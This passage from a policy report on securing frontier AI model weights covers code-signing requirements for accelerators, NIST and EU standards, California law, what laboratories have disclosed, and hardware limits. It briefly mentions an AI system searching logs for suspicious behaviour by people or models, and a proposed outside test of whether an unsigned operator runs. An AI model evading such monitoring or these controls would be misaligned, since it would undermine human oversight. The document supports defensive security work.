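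NIST assumes that users of the overlays have already applied its moderate baseline, a standard selection of controls. That baseline includes allow-by-exception, but SI-7(15), which requires signed code, appears only in the high baseline. A developer's overlay built on the same assumption would have to add SI-7(15).

NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. In late August, NIST's project page still listed the January outline as its latest update. NIST (2025) has also considered linking the catalogue to SP 800-218A, its guidance on developing generative AI securely, if resources allow. The finished overlays will be optional, since NIST suggests that organisations use whichever recommendations apply to them.

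A separate draft, SP 800-239, covers the security of AI data centres, and NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September 2026. It is also voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq expects that government buyers may eventually write it into contracts, as they did with SP 800-53.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. It found that the standards were designed for other environments and that the networks connecting accelerators lack the points where a company would normally inspect traffic and enforce rules. Until a dedicated standard exists, it recommends starting from NIST's high baseline, which includes the code authentication control SI-7(15), and recording where accelerators need something different.

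### Laws

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice is one way for them to show compliance. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to explicitly authorise which software and people may access unreleased model weights, and to review the software interfaces with access to them. This is close to an allow-by-exception rule for programs that access the weights. The code does not require signatures on those programs or on operator binaries.

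California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers choose the controls, so they could comply without signing any operator binaries. But the act also requires them to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to run only signed code on its accelerators would be legally bound to do so in California.

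A binding US standard for AI security would need a new law. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In one of its models, Congress would create an agency that sets standards for high-risk AI developers, inspects them, runs its own penetration tests and can suspend a company's operations. In another, only companies that want to sell AI to the federal government would need to qualify. The paper also describes certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help.

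| Document | What it requires of code | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Two approvals from SL3, and only audited, signed code in the TEE from SL4 | Advice | 2024, no deadline |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Only signed code in weight enclaves, and two people for sensitive operations | Voluntary draft | Ready for use by 2028 or 2029 |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Signed components, approved software and dual authorisation, where an organisation selects them | Compulsory for many federal contractors | In force |
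| NIST's overlay for AI developers | Not yet settled | Optional | 2027, if resources allow |
| EU code of practice | Explicit authorisation of software that can access unreleased weights | Voluntary | In use |
| California's act | A published account of how the company protects its weights | Binding on large developers | In force since January 2026 |

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published more detail than most laboratories. Its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger protection of models with more dangerous abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) listed on the policy's web page the controls it planned for its next security standard, ASL-3. The standard would require provenance data for software packages, review of production code and authorisation by several people for access to the weights. Only approved software would run on endpoints, which appear to be employees'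 computers, so the rule probably does not cover operator binaries. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding and said that many of the controls were already in place, but did not say which.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-party review exists largely to stop such people. Anthropic may well have kept its review rules, but the standard no longer requires them to stop a skilled employee. RAND's SL3 still covers insiders.

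Under its current *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The improvements would harden its systems against theft of weights and interference with training. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for platform security, as it starts to run more of its own data centres and servers. All full-time employees can read the complete roadmap, but the published version omits sensitive details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list includes signed operator binaries. Anthropic also aims to have a central record of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

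The hardening goal may come late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and the hardening goal is not on its list of goals it expects to have met by then.

Less is public about comparable commitments elsewhere. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, looked at the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. His criticism concerns what the companies promised in those versions, which can differ from what they do. Google's published account of its admission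 checks, for example, describes much stronger practice than SL2 requires.

| Company | What it reports | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Review of production code, provenance for packages, and a prototype that checks outputs against the weights | None described for these controls. Since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company can request outside review of its risk reports |
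| Google | Admission checks on production jobs, with exceptions for some machine learning work | NCC Group reviewed Private AI Compute, at Google's expense |
| OpenAI | Replacement of exposed signing certificates and new controls on outside packages | None described in its incident reports |
| Meta | Attested software for WhatsApp's AI features | A third party keeps the log of software hashes |
| xAI | Review of changes to system prompts | None described, and somebody got around the review in May 2025 |

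None of these accounts includes an outside test of whether the company's accelerators would reject an unsigned operator binary. An auditor could run one in an afternoon. Using a company account that can start jobs, she would try to load a harmless unsigned operator and record whether the chip runs it and whether anybody notices. RAND already recommends giving outside teams employee credentials to test for insider threats at SL3. A company could publish the result without revealing how its defences work.

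### Arguments over cost, speed and benefit

Rules on code take up researchers' time, and experts disagree about how much. Those RAND consulted argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some thought limiting the output of machines with access to the weights would be very useful and hardly affect legitimate work. Others expected it to cause severe harm for no benefit.

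In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments, though without equally strong physical security, and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It has not published the measurements, which would be the best evidence in the argument over isolated networks.

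Nevo answers the cost objection by arguing that the country should build the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Building the tools does not itself slow AI development. The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach and aims for laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months.

The weakness of this reply is that some of the review work cannot be done in advance. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 unreviewed research programs that need the weights. Ten qualified reviewers who each approve two programs a day would get through 2,500 in six months of 125 working days, leaving 500, and researchers would have written new programs in the meantime. A laboratory that wants to be able to switch therefore has to review and sign its most important tools beforehand and discard many of the rest.

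Speed matters even more to competing companies, because a laboratory that delays each sensitive change by a day falls behind a rival that doesn't. Nevo argues that this justifies government action, since companies that invest heavily in security on their own put themselves at a disadvantage. A mandate would remove that disadvantage between the companies it covers, but not against laboratories in other countries.

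He also argues that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that code controls cost a company $20 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the controls save it $5 million a year on average, so it has no commercial reason to adopt them. If the theft would also cost the public $5 billion, the controls save another $50 million a year, and society would be better off with them. The conclusion depends heavily on the one-percentage-point reduction, which nobody has measured.

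The most serious objection to a mandate is the lack of evidence that signing reduces theft. RAND based its levels on expert judgement, and no published study compares thefts at companies with and without signed accelerator code. Attackers also got malicious code through signed pipelines at TanStack and Red Hat. Supporters can fairly reply that signatures were meant to work alongside other defences. RAND wants four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it expects the strongest attackers to know flaws that nobody else has found. A company can also test the mechanism, for instance by paying an outside team to try to run unapproved code, even if it cannot measure how many thefts signing prevented.

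A strict mandate could also burden small companies and discourage innovation, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge. They rate government-enforced standards best for security and compliance but worst for the burden on industry, and self-regulation the opposite. These are judgements drawn from other industries. They suggest tying requirements to each company's risk and size. For accelerator code, a law could require signed operators only on machines that hold the weights of the most dangerous models, and exempt a start-up's small model.

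### What current hardware allows

A mandate can also fail because no product can satisfy it. The table lists the main requirements with the mechanisms that would meet them. Its answers about accelerators apply to NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations.

| Requirement | Origin | Mechanism | Possible on current hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve sensitive code | RAND, SL3 | Protected branch that accepts only reviewed revisions | Yes |
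| A 24-hour delay before approval | RAND, SL4 | Timer in the version control system | Yes |
| SLSA Level 3 for all software | RAND, SL4 | Isolated build service, with provenance checked at admission | Yes for the company's own code, but outside suppliers have to provide their own provenance |
| Only approved programs run on the host | CM-7(5) and RAND, SL4 | Admission check and enforcement by the operating system | Yes on servers with a fixed purpose, with extra work for Python |
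| Two people authorise operations on the weights | AC-3(2) | Split key or a key service that needs two approvals | Yes |
| Accelerators run only the manufacturer's firmware | SI-7(10) | Signature check when the chip starts | Yes |
| Only audited, signed code runs in the TEE | RAND, SL4 | Signed loader, with keys released after attestation | Partly, because the company must trust the CPU's TEE and the software inside it |
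| The TEE resists physical attacks | RAND, SL4 | Tamper-resistant hardware | No, so the company depends on guards and locked rooms |
| The accelerator checks every operator binary | SI-7(15) | Signature check in the chip's firmware | No |
| Nobody can combine approved operations to leak data | SI-7(15) | Approved sequences or fused operators | Sequence checks exist only as a research prototype, and fused operators still need a signed loader on the host |
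| Hardware prevents any output of the weights | RAND, SL5 | Device similar to an HSM for whole models | No |

A company can meet the requirements for review, builds and admission with software available now. It needs the chip maker's help to meet those that depend on the accelerator, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little leverage because so few companies sell this hardware.

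If chip makers had operator checks ready in 2027, the new chips would not displace the old ones before late 2030, even on Petrie and Aarne's fastest estimate, which is after the SL5 draft's target. A laboratory could move sooner by buying the new chips only for its weight enclaves and keeping its older accelerators for work that never touches the protected weights.
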